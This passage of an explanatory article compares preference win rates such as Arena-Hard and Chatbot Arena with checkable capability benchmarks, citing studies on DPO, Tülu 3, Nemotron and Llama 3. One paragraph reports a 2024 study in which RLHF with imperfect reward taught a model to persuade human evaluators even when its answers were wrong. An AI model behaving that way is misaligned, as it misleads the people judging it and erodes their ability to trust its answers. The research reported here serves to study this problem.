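UltraFeedback had a different effect in three experiments by Feuer and colleagues, who used it to tune versions of Llama 3 8B with DPO. Arena-Hard scores rose by 8.1, 22.8 and 4.6 points, while average scores on tests of world knowledge fell by 1.0, 1.8 and 1.8 points. These losses were small but larger than the margin of error. Whether preference tuning adds capability therefore seems to depend on what the preferred answers are better at.

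The two measures also changed differently during the training of the largest Tülu 3 model. DPO produced most of the 405B model's rise in win rate but lowered its MATH score from 63.4% to 59.9%. The last stage of training, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, raised the MATH score to 67.3% but added only 1.6 points to the win rate. Someone looking only at the win rate would have credited DPO with nearly all the progress.

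Nvidia's Nemotron 70B is an even clearer case, because it is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chat model with further tuning. In Lambert and colleagues' tests, its win rate was 66.1%, against 33.4% for Meta's version. That is a difference of 1.36 in log-odds, three times the gap between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on the same benchmark. Yet Nemotron scored lower than Meta's version on ten of the eleven other tests, with 84.7% against 93.7% on GSM8K. It scored half a point higher on the remaining one, a programming test.

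### Do easy prompts hide differences?

If both models can answer a request correctly, a judge has to choose between them based on presentation. The more capable model can show its advantage only on harder requests. In May 2024, LMSYS's *What’s up with Llama 3?* examined why Llama 3 70B had risen to the top of the English rankings on Chatbot Arena. Excluding ties, Llama 3 70B won between 48% and 51% of its battles against each of five leading proprietary models.

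For 1,000 battles between Llama 3 and the top three models, GPT-4 Turbo counted how many of Arena-Hard's seven difficulty criteria each prompt met. Llama 3's win rate was above 50% on prompts that met the fewest criteria and fell to the low 40s as prompts met more of them. It did best on open-ended creative requests, such as writing the first chapter of a novel, with a win rate of about 60%, and worst on logic puzzles and mathematical word problems.

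LMSYS also found that Llama 3's answers were friendlier and used more exclamation marks than its opponents'. These traits were only slightly more common in the battles it won, so tone explains at most part of its success.

About 27% of Arena prompts counted as hard in this analysis. A simple calculation shows how such a mix can shrink a gap. Suppose a 70B model wins 90% of comparisons with a 7B model on hard prompts and 50% on the others. Its overall win rate is

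0.27 × 90% + 0.73 × 50% = 61%.

The numbers are invented, but the result is close to the expected scores on Arena for models of about 7B and 70B. Actual votes suggest a weaker effect, since Llama 3 70B's expected score against the 8B model was 58% on hard prompts and 57% overall. Voters may miss many errors on hard prompts, and a 7B model may also be worse on easy ones. Easy prompts hide part of the gap between sizes, but the Arena data don't show that they hide most of it.

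The average can also hide differences between languages. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models in 116 languages. Ratings fitted to votes in a single language or language family spread the models much further apart than ratings fitted to all the votes. Small groups of votes exaggerate the spread by chance, but random groups produced smaller spreads than the language groups did. The top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average between the overall ranking and the rankings for individual language families.

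In May 2026, only 50 points separated the first and fiftieth models on Arena's site. Moondra and colleagues convert this gap to a 53% win rate for the leader, though the usual Elo formula gives 57%. Two models with similar overall scores can still perform very differently in the language a particular user needs.

### What checkable tests miss

A capability benchmark usually scores only a short extracted answer, so a model gets no credit for explaining clearly, using a suitable tone or addressing what the person wanted. In the imitation study, the base models often failed to follow instructions at all, while the tuned models stayed on task. That is a large improvement for anyone trying to use them, even though their scores on Natural Questions fell.

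Correct answers can also be unconvincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared two ways of rewarding a model. With the usual imperfect reward, the model learned to persuade human evaluators even when it was wrong. When rewarded only for correct answers, it was right more often, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On question answering, its explanations were often so unconvincing that evaluators said they were unsure. On programming, however, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

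Some of the gain from tuning may come from ability that the base model had but rarely showed. *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh, Evuru et al., 2024) compared answers from tuned Llama 2 models, token by token, with what the base model would have written at the same point. With LoRA, a method that trains only a small set of added weights, the tuned model mostly chose tokens that the base model already favoured. The differences were mostly in the first 5% of each sentence.

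Full fine-tuning changed the answers much more but did not improve them. Models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples scored higher on factual accuracy and usefulness than models fully tuned on the 326,000 examples of the Tülu 2 mixture. When fully tuned models hallucinated, they often used details from similar tuning examples. Ghosh and colleagues studied instruction tuning, but they note that models trained with RLHF resemble the LoRA models in this respect. On this account, a higher win rate after tuning can reflect more useful answers without any gain in knowledge.

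Tests with checkable answers can also mismeasure capability. Qwen2.5 72B scored 34.2% on DROP, a reading test, while the 7B version scored 54.4%. Lambert and colleagues attribute many such low scores to answers in the wrong format. Llama-2-Chat 13B solved only 9% of GSM8K in Ivison and colleagues' tests, although its base model had scored 34.3% in Mistral's. Chat tuning is unlikely to have removed that much ability, so the test probably understated what the chat model could do.

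DPO also lowered Tülu 2 70B's score on TydiQA from 53.6 to 35.8. TydiQA contains questions in several languages and is scored by word overlap with a short reference answer, so a wordier model can score lower without having lost any knowledge. UltraFeedback contains prompts from the TruthfulQA benchmark, so Ivison and colleagues excluded that test from their comparisons to avoid contamination.

### Where the two measures agree

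The best evidence that human preferences follow capability comes from a single model family, Llama 2-Chat. Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues (2025), in *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models*, compared each of its 7B, 13B, 34B and 70B models with the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. More than 2,000 paid annotators judged the models on 11,291 single requests and 2,081 longer conversations. The team also ran the four Llama models on 160 capability benchmarks.

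Most benchmarks correlated strongly with the annotators' preferences. But most correlated negatively with preferences on safety and on prompts designed to provoke harmful or dishonest answers, and there was little correlation on language assistance and open question answering.

Four models are very few for such an analysis. Any two measures that improve steadily with size will correlate, whether or not one causes the other. The study therefore supports using preferences to detect the general improvement that comes with size, but it can't show which capabilities the annotators were responding to. Schaeffer and colleagues warn against applying their predictions too readily to other models.

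Recent open models show a similar pattern. *Ministral 3* (2026), a paper on Mistral AI's small models, lists Arena-Hard and MATH results for nine models without extended reasoning.

| Model | Arena-Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 3B | 30.5 | 83.0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 50.9 | 87.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 55.1 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 16.3 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 43.8 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 52.8 | 94.6 |
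| Gemma 3 4B | 31.8 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 43.6 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 42.7 | 87.0 |

Within each family, the larger model is ahead on both measures in all seven pairs. If Qwen3 14B and Qwen3-VL count as separate families, the two measures agree on which model is ahead in 24 of the 29 pairs from different families. They agree less often when the Arena-Hard scores are close. Six of the 29 pairs are less than three points apart on Arena-Hard, and the measures agree on only three of them, no better than chance. They agree on 21 of the other 23.

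Even a large difference in win rate can be misleading about capability. In Ettinger and colleagues' comparison, a 32B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 won 26.2% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and scored 92.6% on MATH, while Gemma 2 27B won 39.8% and scored 51.5%. Across the nine models with both results, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and MATH is 0.60, or 0.83 without Qwen2.5 32B, whose unusually high win rate is doubtful. Nine models is a small sample, and MATH tests only one capability.

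Feuer and colleagues found lower agreement between benchmarks across eight leading models. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.81 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. With eight models, the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.4 to 0.9, so the data are compatible with almost no relationship or a strong one.

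### When a small difference is evidence of capability

A small difference in win rate is reasonable evidence of greater capability if it exceeds sampling error and the models differ only in size. The models should share a base model family, tuning stages and tuning data, and the evaluator should use the same prompts and judge for both. Tülu 2 7B and 13B, both without DPO, meet these conditions. The 13B model led by 5.0 points in win rate, 5.0 on MMLU and 12.0 on GSM8K.

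If two models have the same base but different preference tuning, even a large difference in win rate is weak evidence of a difference in capability. For models from different families, a difference of two or three points is almost no evidence, and a large one is only suggestive. The evidence is stronger when the prompts require a correct answer and the judge can recognise one.

The most useful second measurement is a test of the skill that matters, with checkable answers, and it can be quite small. If the 1.5-point difference in win rate between Tülu 2 7B with DPO and the 70B model without it is real, detecting it with 80% power would take about 8,500 prompts, assuming the two results were independent. Detecting the GSM8K gap between the same models would take about 25 questions, and the MMLU gap about 135.

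The test should cover the user's own kind of work. Someone who wants help with accounting could write a few dozen problems with known answers and run both models on them. New questions are better than a famous benchmark, which either model may have been trained on. A person should also read some of the failures to check that wrong formatting didn't cause them.

Many requests have no answer key. For those, someone who knows the subject can mark factual errors in both models' answers without knowing which model wrote them, focusing on prompts where the judge preferred the smaller model. If the smaller model's winning answers contain more errors than the larger model's, its win rate overstates its capability. If they are just as accurate and easier to follow, users have a good reason to choose the smaller model for that work.
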